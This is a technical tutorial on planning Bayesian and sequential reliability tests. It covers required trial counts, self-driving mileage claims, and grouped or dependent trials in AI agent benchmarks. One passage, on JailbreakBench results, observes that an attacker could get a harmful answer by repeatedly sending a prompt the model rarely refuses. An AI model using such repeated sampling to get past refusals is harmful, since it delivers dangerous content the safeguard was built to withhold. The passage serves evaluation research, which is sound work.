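1. After many trials, the posterior is roughly a bell curve centred on the observed rate $s/n$. If that rate is near $\theta$, the curve's standard deviation is about $\sqrt{\theta(1-\theta)/n}$.
2. The tester accepts when $s/n$ exceeds $\theta$ by at least $z$ standard deviations, where $z = 1.645$ for a credible level of 0.95.
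3. The observed rate will typically be close to the true $p$, so acceptance becomes likely once $p - \theta \geq z\sqrt{\theta(1-\theta)/n}$.
4. Solving for $n$ gives

$$n \approx \frac{\theta(1-\theta)\,z^2}{(p-\theta)^2}.$$

For $\theta = 0.9$, this is 97 trials if $p = 0.95$, 609 if $p = 0.92$ and 2,435 if $p = 0.91$. Cutting the margin $p - \theta$ to a fifth multiplies the count by 25. Rejecting a system that falls short of the requirement by the same margin takes about as many trials.

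These counts give only about an even chance of acceptance, because the observed rate falls below $p$ about half the time. An exact calculation with a uniform prior gives the controller with $p = 0.95$ a 46% chance of passing a single check after 97 runs. For a better chance, the tester has to allow for bad luck in the observed rate as well:

$$n \approx \left(\frac{z\sqrt{\theta(1-\theta)} + z'\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p-\theta}\right)^2.$$

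Here $z'$ is 0.842 for an 80% chance of acceptance and 1.645 for a 95% chance. At $p = 0.95$, an 80% chance requires 183 trials and a 95% chance requires 290.

### The least that any stopping rule needs

A sequential test can finish earlier than this, and information theory limits how much earlier. The **information distance** from $p$ to $\theta$, also known as the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is

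$$d(p,\theta) = p\ln\frac{p}{\theta} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-\theta}.$$

$d(p,\theta)$ measures how much evidence one trial gives, on average, that the success probability is $p$ and not $\theta$. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observed results at $p$ divided by their probability at $\theta$. A success multiplies this ratio by $p/\theta$ and a failure multiplies it by $(1-p)/(1-\theta)$, so when $p$ is the true value, each trial adds $d(p,\theta)$ on average to the ratio's logarithm.

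Suppose a test accepts a system at $\theta$ with probability $a$ and a system at $p$ with probability $1-r$.

1. If the true value is $p$ and the test lasts $E[N]$ trials on average, the log ratio at the end averages $E[N]\,d(p,\theta)$. This is Wald's identity.
2. The records that lead to acceptance are, taken together, $(1-r)/a$ times as probable at $p$ as at $\theta$. Jensen's inequality (the average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average), applied to the inverse ratio, shows that the log ratio over those records averages at least $\ln\frac{1-r}{a}$.
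3. By the same argument, the log ratio over the other records averages at least $\ln\frac{r}{1-a}$.
4. Weighting the two averages by $1-r$ and $r$ and dividing by $d(p,\theta)$ gives

$$E[N] \geq \frac{(1-r)\ln\frac{1-r}{a} + r\ln\frac{r}{1-a}}{d(p,\theta)}.$$

With $a$ and $r$ both at 5%, the numerator is 2.65. For $\theta = 0.9$, the next table compares the resulting floor with the fixed number of trials that gives the same error rates.

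| True $p$ | Fixed number of trials | Lowest possible average with any stopping rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 290 | 159 |
| 0.92 | 2,210 | 1,120 |
| 0.91 | 9,300 | 4,630 |

Stopping early can therefore save about half the trials on average, and no other rule will save much more without allowing more errors. Wald's test comes close to the minimum average number of trials when the true success probability is one of the two values it compares. For example, when the test compares 0.85 with 0.95 and the controller has $p = 0.95$, the minimum average is 52 trials and the test averages about 55.

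For a system that never fails, $d(1,\theta) = -\ln\theta$ and $r$ can be zero, so the lower bound becomes $\ln 0.05/\ln\theta$. This is again the length of the unbroken run of successes, which rounds up to 29 for $\theta = 0.9$.

The floor applies to a test designed for one particular $p$, which the tester doesn't know. A test that has to work for every $p$ above $\theta$ needs more trials. Farrell (1964), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Expected Sample Size in Certain One Sided Tests*, proved that the average number of trials multiplied by the squared margin grows without limit as the margin shrinks. In the formulas above, that product approaches a constant, so they underestimate the trials needed when $p$ is very close to $\theta$. The law of the iterated logarithm suggests that the correction grows slowly, since a boundary that chance rarely crosses has to widen only in proportion to $\sqrt{\ln\ln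 n}$.

A rule that is certain to eventually accept a good system has $r = 0$, which raises the floor at $p = 0.95$ to 179 runs. The one-sided sequence from the previous section came fairly close to this floor, accepting at run 198 when every 20th run failed. Pollak and Siegmund (1975), in *Approximations to the Expected Sample Size of Certain Sequential Tests*, give formulas for the average length of tests that, like this one, average the likelihood over a prior. In their simulations, the formulas stayed accurate at sample sizes that testers would meet in practice.

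### What small samples do to estimates and intervals

A small sample can make a system look nearly perfect. With the Jeffreys prior, nine straight successes bring the posterior mean to 0.95, but the posterior probability that $p$ is at least 0.95 is only 0.67. A system with $p = 0.8$ has a 13% chance of producing the same record. Chang argues that an estimate close to 0 or 1 is, by itself, a poor reason to stop. Chang's proposed rule also requires a narrow interval and an estimate that has stopped changing.

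An interval's **coverage** is the share of repeated tests in which it contains the true $p$. Brown, Cai and DasGupta showed that the coverage of the usual large-sample interval jumps up and down as $n$ and $p$ change, and that it can get worse with more data. For a controller with $p = 0.95$, the 95% interval contains the true value in 92% of tests with 50 runs, but only 81% of tests with 60 runs. The drop comes from tests with exactly one failure. With 50 runs, one failure gives an interval that starts at 0.941 and includes 0.95, but with 60 runs the interval starts at 0.951 and misses it.

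The coverage of a credible interval also varies with the true $p$, even though it is right on average over the prior. With 20 runs and a uniform prior, the equal-tailed 95% interval contains the true value 97% of the time if $p = 0.94$ and 92% of the time if $p = 0.95$. It never contains $p = 0.999$, because even the interval for 20 successes ends at 0.9988. A one-sided bound or a highest-density interval avoids this problem.

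Stopping on a good streak also inflates the estimate. The Bayes-factor rule with $T = 19$ wrongly accepts the controller with $p = 0.89$ about half the time. In the tests that end in acceptance, the observed success rate averages 98%, because most of them stopped after ten successes in a row. Part of this inflation comes from looking only at accepted tests, and the rest comes from stopping early. If the tester always ran 67 trials and accepted the controller if it failed at most five times, the accepted tests would still average 94%.

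The posterior mean overestimates less, because the uniform prior lowers the estimate for short tests with no failures. It still averages 0.916 over the accepted tests, above the true 0.89. Running a fresh batch of fixed size after acceptance, and reporting its success rate separately, gives an unbiased estimate but requires extra trials.

### Very high reliability

The rule of three gives impractically long tests when failures can kill people. A common target for flight-control systems is at most one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Showing that a system meets this target at the 95% level takes about three billion hours without such a failure, which is 342,000 years of continuous running on one machine or 342 years on a thousand.

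In 1993 Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, and separately Ricky Butler and George Finelli, argued that nobody can establish such reliability for software by testing alone. Better software doesn't reduce the number of trials needed, because that number already assumes that the system never fails. Confidence at this level has to come partly from other evidence, such as the design and its verification. Almost 30 years later, Zhao and colleagues wrote that how to combine such evidence soundly with test results was still an open question.

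The problem is milder for cars. Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, the 2016 RAND Corporation study mentioned earlier, gets its figure of 275 million miles without a death from $\ln 0.05/\ln\theta$, with $\theta = 0.9999999891$ to match the human death rate. A fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the corresponding claim about injuries takes only 3.9 million miles without an injury, which the same fleet could drive in two months.

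Showing that the cars are *better* than human drivers is much harder, because the margin is small. If their true death rate were 20% below the human rate, the formula for systems close to $\theta$ would give 6.2 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock get 5 billion, because they calculate the random spread from the cars' own lower rate. With that many miles, the cars would still have only a 50% chance of passing. An 80% chance would take 11 billion miles, or 500 years of driving by the same fleet. If the cars were only 5% better, an 80% chance would take 215 billion miles.

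Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove self-driving cars safe by test-driving alone before selling rides. Google's fleet had covered about 1.3 million miles at the time.

### Waymo's 271 million miles

Ten years later, the mileage no longer looks impossible. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reported that the company's cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Waymo puts the total at 271.3 million, almost exactly RAND's number. This does not show that Waymo's cars are at least as safe as human drivers when it comes to deaths.

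The requirement of 275 million miles applies only if no deaths occur, and Waymo's cars have been involved in at least one fatal crash. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo turning into a parking lot. The collision threw the rider into the path of another car, and the rider died. Nothing in the account suggests that the Waymo was at fault, but RAND's human rate counts deaths regardless of fault, so a fair comparison has to count this one too. With a uniform prior, one death raises the requirement to 435 million miles, and a second would raise it to 578 million.

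At the rate for human drivers, 271 million miles would result in about three deaths on average. Random variation in such a small number is too large for a useful comparison, so Waymo doesn't report deaths separately.

The miles also come from many versions of the software. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that constant changes make it hard to draw firm conclusions from old miles. Waymo replies that pooling versions is normal in vehicle safety research, that recent miles make up most of the total, and that splitting the data would weaken the statistics. Reimer and Waymo are both right. But the total alone can't support a claim about the current version, which needs either miles from that version or a reason to think that earlier versions were no safer than it.

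RAND's rate also covers every kind of road and vehicle in the United States, while Waymo's miles come from five metropolitan areas with little snow. Waymo compares crash rates only on surface streets because it has driven too few freeway miles to do so there. On November 11, 2026, California barred its driverless cars from freeways after three of them entered an active construction closure, among other incidents. Waymo said no collisions or injuries resulted. Any number of incident-free miles on city streets would provide little evidence of how the cars handle a freeway construction closure.

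Splitting driverless miles into comparable groups quickly produces small samples. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* covers about 50 million driverless miles. It found a crash rate 68% lower than that of human drivers overall, but 4% higher in Austin, where there was relatively little driving data.

Waymo has driven enough miles to estimate the rates of more common events. It reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, the reduction is 95%, or about three crashes where the human benchmark predicts 58. Chance could not plausibly produce a gap that large, but the benchmark may not be fair, and the result may not carry over to new roads or new software.

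### Setting the budget

A tester can turn these calculations into a plan before the first run. For the fuel controller, it might go like this:

1. **Choose $\theta$ and $c$.** The requirement is 0.9 and the credible level is 0.95, with a uniform prior.
2. **Choose the margin.** The tester decides how good a controller has to be before failing to accept it would be a costly mistake. Here that value is $p = 0.95$, a margin of 0.05.
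3. **Calculate the best case.** Acceptance takes at least 28 straight successes. If the budget is smaller than this, no result can lead to acceptance, and the tester should change the plan before running anything.
4. **Calculate the hard case.** A controller with $p = 0.95$ needs about 290 runs for a 95% chance of acceptance. A sequential test with 5% error rates would need at least 159 on average, and sometimes many more.
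5. **Calculate the chance of acceptance for the budget available.** The binomial formula is enough for a single check at the end. For a sequential rule, the tester can use the forward recursion.

With 290 runs, the tester can accept up to 20 failures, and a controller with $p = 0.95$ passes about 94% of the time. With only 60 runs, the tester can accept at most two failures. With that limit, a controller with $p = 0.95$ passes 42% of the time, one with $p = 0.98$ passes 88% of the time, and one with $p = 0.99$ passes 98% of the time. So 60 runs are enough if the engineers expect the controller to fail in at most 2% of runs. Otherwise "undecided" is the most likely outcome, and the tester may use all 60 runs without learning much.

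If the hard case needs too many trials, widening the margin reduces the count most, since doubling it cuts the count to about a quarter. However, some adequate systems will then fail to win acceptance. Lowering $c$ reduces the count less. A stronger prior also reduces it, but the tester needs evidence to justify one, not just a limited budget. When even the best case needs too many trials, as it did for road deaths in 2016, more trials of the same kind won't help in time. Kalra and Paddock recommended simulation, tests of chosen scenarios and pilot programmes, along with regulations that change as the evidence comes in.

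## Checking that the trials are independent and alike

A trial count from a plan like the one above is right only if the trials are independent and all share one success probability $p$. Testers often break these conditions without noticing, for example by running the same few tasks many times or by repairing the system halfway through. The formulas still return a posterior then, but it is usually too narrow.

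### Trials that come in groups

Suppose a tester wants to know if an AI agent succeeds at a certain kind of task at least 90% of the time. The tester runs the agent ten times on each of 20 tasks, and 190 of the 200 trials succeed. With a uniform prior, the usual formula gives a probability of 0.992 that $p \geq 0.9$, which is high enough to accept the agent. But all ten failures came from two tasks, six from one and four from the other. On the other 18 tasks, the later runs added little to what the first few had shown.

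Suppose each task has its own success probability $P$, which varies between tasks according to a Beta($a$, $b$) distribution. Then $P$ has mean $\mu = a/(a+b)$ and variance $\rho\,\mu(1-\mu)$, where $\rho = 1/(a+b+1)$.

1. A single trial on a randomly chosen task succeeds with probability $\mu$, so its variance is $\mu(1-\mu)$.
2. Two trials on the same task both succeed with probability $P^2$, which averages $\mu^2 + \rho\,\mu(1-\mu)$. Their covariance is therefore $\rho\,\mu(1-\mu)$, which makes $\rho$ the correlation between them.
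3. The number of successes in $m$ trials on one task has a variance made up of $m$ single variances and $m(m-1)$ covariances:

$$m\,\mu(1-\mu)\,\bigl[1+(m-1)\rho\bigr].$$

Independent trials would give only the part before the bracket. Statisticians call the bracket the **design effect**. Dividing the number of trials by it gives the **effective sample size**, the number of independent trials that would carry about as much information:

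$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

With 20 tasks, ten runs each and $\rho = 0.5$, the effective sample size is $200/5.5 \approx 36$. If the groups differ in size, the average size is a reasonable value for $m$, according to *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026).

When outcomes are grouped by task, the tasks' scores vary more than they would if the trials were independent. In the example, the number of successes per task has a variance of 2.47, while ten independent trials at a 95% success rate would give $10 \times 0.95 \times 0.05 = 0.475$. The ratio is 5.2, and setting it equal to $1 + 9\rho$ gives a within-task correlation of $\rho \approx 0.47$. If the ten failures had come from ten different tasks, the ratio would have been 0.55, with no sign of grouping.

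With $\rho = 0.5$, the counts scale down to 36 trials at the same 95% success rate, and the probability that $p \geq 0.9$ falls from 0.992 to about 0.77, so the agent should not pass yet. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) points out that this scaling is a shortcut, because the design effect describes only the variance. The fuller method gives each task's count a beta-binomial likelihood and puts a prior on both $\mu$ and $\rho$. Two failing tasks are too few to estimate $\rho$ precisely, so the tester should at least try several values of $\rho$.

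Repeating the same tasks more times doesn't solve the problem, because as $m$ grows, the effective sample size approaches the number of tasks divided by $\rho$, which is 40 here. A thousand runs per task would give a barely larger effective sample size than ten runs per task. Running 200 different tasks once each would give an effective sample size of 200.

All this assumes that the verdict applies to other tasks like these 20. If the agent will only ever face these same 20, the differences between them add no uncertainty. The variance of the overall success rate is then $\mu(1-\mu)(1-\rho)/n$, and the 200 trials give as precise an estimate as 400 independent ones. (Optstop's overall score also treats the questions as fixed.) A report should therefore state whether its verdict covers only the tested tasks or also others like them.

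Correlated questions can make a large benchmark's effective sample size much smaller. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) tests language models on choosing maintenance actions for industrial equipment, and builds an average of about 45 questions from each rule. Answers to questions from the same rule had a correlation of about 0.9, so several thousand questions gave only about as much information as 130 independent ones. Accounting for this increased the margin of error for a model scoring 75% from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points, and the benchmark could not distinguish three leading models whose main scores were within one point of each other.

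Grouping is an even bigger problem for a stopping rule. Suppose an agent's average success probability is 0.8, with $\rho = 0.5$, and the tester finishes all ten runs on one task before starting the next. The agent then has a 16% chance of starting with 28 straight successes, which is enough for the posterior-threshold rule to accept it as meeting a 90% requirement. With independent trials, the chance would be 0.2%. Running every task once before repeating any avoids most of this problem, because the early trials then come from different tasks.

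### Conditions that differ

Sometimes the tester knows what makes the trials differ. Zuliani and colleagues' fuel controller succeeded in about 98% of runs at one set of sensor fault rates and about 85% at another. If an engine spends 90% of its time in the first condition and 10% in the second, its overall success probability is $0.9 \times 0.98 + 0.1 \times 0.85 = 0.967$. With the proportions reversed, it is 0.863, which falls short of a 90% requirement. Pooling the trials gives the right estimate only if the test used the two conditions in the same proportions as the engine will meet them.

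When trials run under different conditions, the tester can record each trial's condition and keep one Beta posterior per condition. Weighting the conditions by how often they will occur in use then gives an overall estimate. The tester can also check a requirement for each condition, which isn't possible with a pooled count.

Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, did this for language models, treating each prompt in a benchmark as its own condition. They wanted the number of prompts on which a model succeeds with a probability above some threshold, such as 0.9. Their method chooses where to spend the next run:

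1. For each prompt, calculate the posterior probability $g$ that its success probability is above the threshold. The prompt contributes $g(1-g)$ to the variance of the total.
2. Calculate how much one more run on that prompt would reduce this contribution on average, over both possible results.
3. Run the prompt with the largest expected reduction, update its posterior and repeat.

With a uniform prior, a prompt that has failed five times out of five is almost certainly below 0.9, so there is no point in running it again. A prompt that has succeeded nine times out of nine has a 0.65 probability of being above 0.9, so it gets more runs.

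Kher and colleagues compared this method with cycling through the prompts in order. Their method needed 43% to 44% fewer runs on two benchmarks for AI agents, one with household tasks in a text simulation and one with questions that need a web search. It needed more than 50% fewer on MT-Bench, which compares two models' answers to the same prompt. On JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests that a model should refuse, it saved almost no runs at a threshold of 0.95. The model refused nearly every prompt nearly every time, and confirming a rate above 0.95 took many runs on most prompts. At thresholds of 0.8 or lower, the method saved 54% to 84% of the runs on JailbreakBench. These savings apply to counting prompts above a threshold, and the paper doesn't show that they carry over to estimating the average success rate.

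The separate posteriors also showed differences between prompts that an average hides. On MT-Bench, each model won about half the comparisons overall, but one model won more than 75% of the time on 23 of the 80 prompts, the other did so on about 20, and neither won consistently on the rest. On JailbreakBench, there was a 90% probability that the model refused at least one harmful prompt less than 2% of the time, so an attacker could get an answer by repeating that prompt.

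Kher and colleagues also argue that a single run overstates reliability, because a model that answered 17 of 27 web-search questions correctly in one run probably had a success probability above 0.9 on only about six. That comparison is unfair, since one correct answer doesn't imply a 90% success rate. Comparing averages is a better test, and the gap was smaller there, with 63% correct in the single run against an estimate of 54%.

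This method gives uncertain prompts more runs, so the raw success rate over all runs gives those prompts too much weight, and the tester should average the prompts' own estimates instead. The effect of the priors also adds up across conditions. If a system succeeds in five runs out of five in each of 50 conditions, a uniform prior gives every condition a posterior mean of 6/7, so the overall estimate is about 0.857 even though all 250 trials succeeded. With many conditions and few runs in each, it is better to fit one shared Beta distribution to all the conditions, as in the grouped model above, and use it as the prior for each.

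### Road conditions and a pooled accident rate

Road tests for self-driving cars usually pool all miles into one rate. Popov (2025), in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, argues that pooling can give optimistic results, even with the conservative priors described earlier. His invented example has five road conditions, each with its own Beta distribution for the chance of an accident per mile, and a further distribution for how often cars meet each condition. At the start, the worst condition has an expected accident rate of 6.6 per 1,000 miles and makes up 10% of driving.

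Five cars then drive 100 miles each without an accident. The pooled calculation lowers the estimated accident rate, but Popov's raises it from about 2.3 accidents per 1,000 miles to about 2.5, using the means of his distributions. His estimated rate fell for every condition, but 127 of the 500 miles were driven in the worst condition, which raised that condition's expected share of driving from 10% to 23%.

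The rise comes entirely from the changed mix. With the original shares, the same 500 miles would have lowered the estimate to about 2.0. Popov's conclusion is therefore right if the test miles match how people will use the cars, but not if the company chose difficult roads on purpose, because the mix then reflects the test plan. A tester should estimate the accident rates from all the miles, but the mix only from ordinary use.

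The mix of conditions also differs between cars. In a companion paper, *Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)* (2025), Popov proposes estimating each car's accident rate by combining its own mix with accident rates learned from the whole fleet. In the five-car example, the car that drove 45 of its 100 miles in the worst condition would have about 3.2 accidents per 1,000 miles if it kept to that mix. Another, which drove seven miles in that condition, would have about 1.8. The fleet as a whole would meet a limit of 2.5 accidents per 1,000 miles, but the first car would not.

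### Simulators with uncertain settings

When the trials are simulated, a wrong setting in the simulator affects every run in the same way. The error doesn't show in the results, because the runs still agree with each other. The setting has to be judged by how much real data supports it.

In Belzner and Gabor's robot tests, the uncertain setting was the chance that a move goes the wrong way. Their algorithm uses the posterior-threshold rule, but before each simulated run it draws a new value of the setting from a posterior based on the real observations.

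Because each run gets its own draw, the runs are independent trials with a single success probability, the average over all plausible settings. Suppose a robot has made ten moves without an error, and its plan needs ten more correct moves. The best single estimate of the error rate is zero, so every simulated run succeeds and the tester accepts after 28 runs. With fresh draws and a uniform prior on the error rate, a run succeeds with probability

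$$\frac{11}{12}\times\frac{12}{13}\times\cdots\times\frac{20}{21} = \frac{11}{21} \approx 0.52,$$

and the tester rejects the plan.

Belzner and Gabor tried both versions on randomly generated 10 × 10 grids with obstacles on about a fifth of the squares. They drew the true error rate uniformly between 0 and 1, and a failed move went in the opposite direction. They checked each verdict by running the plan 10,000 times with the true error rate. Fresh draws kept both kinds of error within the 5% limit. The single estimate exceeded the limit only for false acceptances, as the example above suggests.

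The limit held in their experiment, but the algorithm doesn't guarantee it. For example, after the same ten observed moves, a plan that succeeds whenever one particular move works has an average success probability of $11/12 \approx 0.917$, so with enough runs the algorithm will usually accept it at a 90% requirement. Yet the probability that the plan's true success rate is at least 0.9 is only $1 - 0.9^{11} \approx 0.69$. The algorithm estimates the chance that the next run will succeed, given what is known about the setting, not the probability that $p$ is at least $\theta$. To estimate that probability, a tester has to draw many settings, estimate $p$ separately for each, and find the share of draws in which $p$ reaches $\theta$.

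### Systems repaired during the test

When a safety-critical system fails a test, engineers normally fix the fault, so the trials before and after the fix come from different systems. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, studied this problem for software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. Each trial was one simulated emergency, and the goal was 99% confidence that the software fails in at most one emergency in 1,000. With a uniform prior, reaching that goal takes 4,602 successes in a row.

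After a failure and a repair, the proposal was to treat the software as new and repeat the same test. This gives no credit for the earlier successes, but it also ignores the failure, which may be a sign of poor work or an overcomplicated design. Littlewood and Wright instead count all the trials and assume that the repair left $p$ unchanged. They call this assumption safe because the removed fault may have caused only a tiny part of the failures.

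| Failures so far | Total trials for 99% confidence that $p \geq 0.999$ | Total trials for a 99% chance that the next 46 all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 4,602 |
| 1 | 6,635 | 9,229 |
| 2 | 8,402 | 13,855 |
| 3 | 10,041 | 18,481 |

If the first failure comes at trial 1,000, the repaired software needs another 5,635 straight successes, about 1,000 more than a restart would require. If it comes at trial 4,602, only 2,033 more are needed. The two approaches require the same number of further successes when the failure comes at trial 2,033, so restarting is too lenient for earlier failures and stricter for later ones.

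The last column uses a requirement that Littlewood and Wright prefer, a forecast that the next 46 trials will all succeed. With $j$ failures in $n$ trials, the chance of this is about $(n/(n+46))^{j+1}$, so each failure adds roughly 4,600 trials to the total. The next test is therefore longer than the original, wherever the failure falls. Littlewood and Wright think this requirement suits critical systems better, because a 99% confidence bound on $p$ leaves a 1% chance that the software is worse than the bound, with no limit on how much worse. Salako and Muhammad repeated the forecast calculation with worst-case priors and needed between 52,320 and 62,567 trials after one failure, instead of 9,229.

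Neither column covers a repair that makes the software worse, as Littlewood and Wright note. Restarting guards roughly against this, since it drops the earlier successes. A tester worried about both problems can require the larger number of new successes, and can first test the repaired part heavily on its own.

The reactor's operators also found it convenient to run the trials one type of emergency at a time. Trials run in that order aren't a random sequence, so the tester can't stop at the first failure and has to complete the whole batch before consulting the table.

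### Trials that affect each other

A failure can make the next trial more likely to fail, for example if it corrupts the software's memory or if difficult inputs arrive in bursts. The tester can look for this by counting the failures that directly follow another failure. With $f$ failures in $n$ independent trials, the expected count is $f(f-1)/n$. For ten failures in 200 trials this is 0.45, and there is less than a 1% chance of three or more.

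A record without failures can't reveal dependence at all, and that is where it misleads most. Salako and Zhao study it in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, using a model with two unknowns. One is the failure probability $q = 1-p$. The other, $\lambda$, is the chance that a failure follows a failure. If $\lambda = q$ the trials are independent, and if $\lambda$ is larger, failures and successes come in clusters. The probability of $n$ straight successes is

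$$(1-q)\left(1-\frac{(1-\lambda)\,q}{1-q}\right)^{n-1}.$$

With independent trials, the probability of a clean record is $(1-q)^n$, which shrinks as the record grows. With $\lambda = 1$ it is $1-q$, because every trial repeats the result of the first. A system that fails 10% of the time then has a 90% chance of a clean record of any length.

This has a strange effect on conservative Bayesian inference, which looks for the worst prior consistent with what the assessor is willing to state. Suppose the assessor is 75% sure that $q$ is at most 0.00001, needs to show that it is at most 0.0001, and gives a 1% chance to positive dependence. The worst prior puts that 1% just above the limit with $\lambda = 1$ and the remaining 24% just above the limit with independent trials. Confidence after $n$ straight successes is then

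$$\frac{0.75\,(1-10^{-5})^n}{0.75\,(1-10^{-5})^n + 0.24\,(1-10^{-4})^n + 0.01\,(1-10^{-4})}.$$

It rises to 0.975 after about 54,000 successes and then falls to 0.34 after 500,000 and below 0.01 after a million. Even a system with $q = 0.00001$ would probably have failed by then, so the clean record becomes better evidence that something is wrong with the test. Salako and Zhao found the same rise and fall with three different Beta priors and a 5% doubt about independence in each direction. Doubt about negative dependence, where failures and successes tend to alternate, made almost no difference to the conclusions drawn from a clean record.

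Their follow-up, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, shows that a small doubt about independence can greatly weaken the bound on $q$. After 100,000 straight successes, the conservative method with independent trials gives 99% confidence that $q$ is below 0.000047. A prior chance of 0.35% that the trials are positively dependent raises that bound to 0.1.

More trials without failures can't remove this doubt, so the assessor has to find the reason for it. As possible reasons, Salako and Zhao mention test inputs that happen to be easy, a generator that never produces the inputs on which the system fails, and scoring that misses failures. An assessor can check the scoring by planting known failures, and can compare the inputs with records from real use. Resetting the system between trials removes dependence caused by its memory.

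If the assessor's 75% is confidence that the system has no faults at all, then a clean record of any length never lowers confidence, which levels off at 0.987 in the example. An isolated failure also helps, because it rules out $\lambda = 1$, under which every trial would have given the same result. Confidence can then climb towards certainty, although this takes far more successes than it would with independent trials.

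### Scoring that makes mistakes

The trials may be perfectly independent and still give the wrong answer if the scoring is unreliable. Let $u$ be the chance that the scorer marks a true success as a success, and $v$ the chance that it marks a true failure as a success. The observed success rate then settles at

$$p_{\text{obs}} = u\,p + v\,(1-p), \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{p_{\text{obs}} - v}{u - v}.$$

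Suppose an automatic scorer recognises 98% of successes but also marks 40% of failures as successes. A system with $p = 0.88$ will appear to succeed $0.98 \times 0.88 + 0.4 \times 0.12 \approx 91\%$ of the time. If the requirement is 90%, the system falls short, but running more trials will make the tester more confident that it passes.

If $u$ and $v$ are known, the tester can correct for them by putting $\theta$ through the same formula, which gives $0.98 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.922$, and testing the observed rate against 0.922 instead of 0.9.

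The scorer's error rates usually aren't known, and the trial results don't reveal them, so someone has to check a sample by hand. Suppose the scorer marks 20 of 50 known failures as successes. With a uniform prior, the posterior for $v$ is Beta(21, 31), with a 95% interval of about 0.28 to 0.54. The corrected requirement could then be anywhere from 0.910 to 0.936. To account for this uncertainty, the tester can draw $u$, $v$ and $p_{\text{obs}}$ from their posteriors many times, calculate $p$ for each draw, and count how often it is at least 0.9. Known failures are scarce when the system is good, so making some deliberately often saves time.

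Strict requirements are sensitive to scoring errors in both directions. If a scorer wrongly fails one success in 500, a perfect system appears to succeed 99.8% of the time and will almost never pass a 99.9% requirement. If the scorer never fails a success but wrongly passes 40% of failures, the number of straight successes needed for 95% confidence rises from about 3,000 to about 5,000.

Scoring each result several times and taking a vote helps only if the scorer's mistakes are independent, and a language model tends to repeat its mistakes. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had models judge the same items ten times each, in 21 combinations of model and prompt. Repeated judgments of an item had correlations between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten of them gave as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent judgments. By the formula used for repeated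 tasks, judgments with correlation $\rho$ can never give more information than $1/\rho$ independent ones, which is at most two here. Adding a second scorer of a different kind, or having a person check a random sample, is a better use of the effort.
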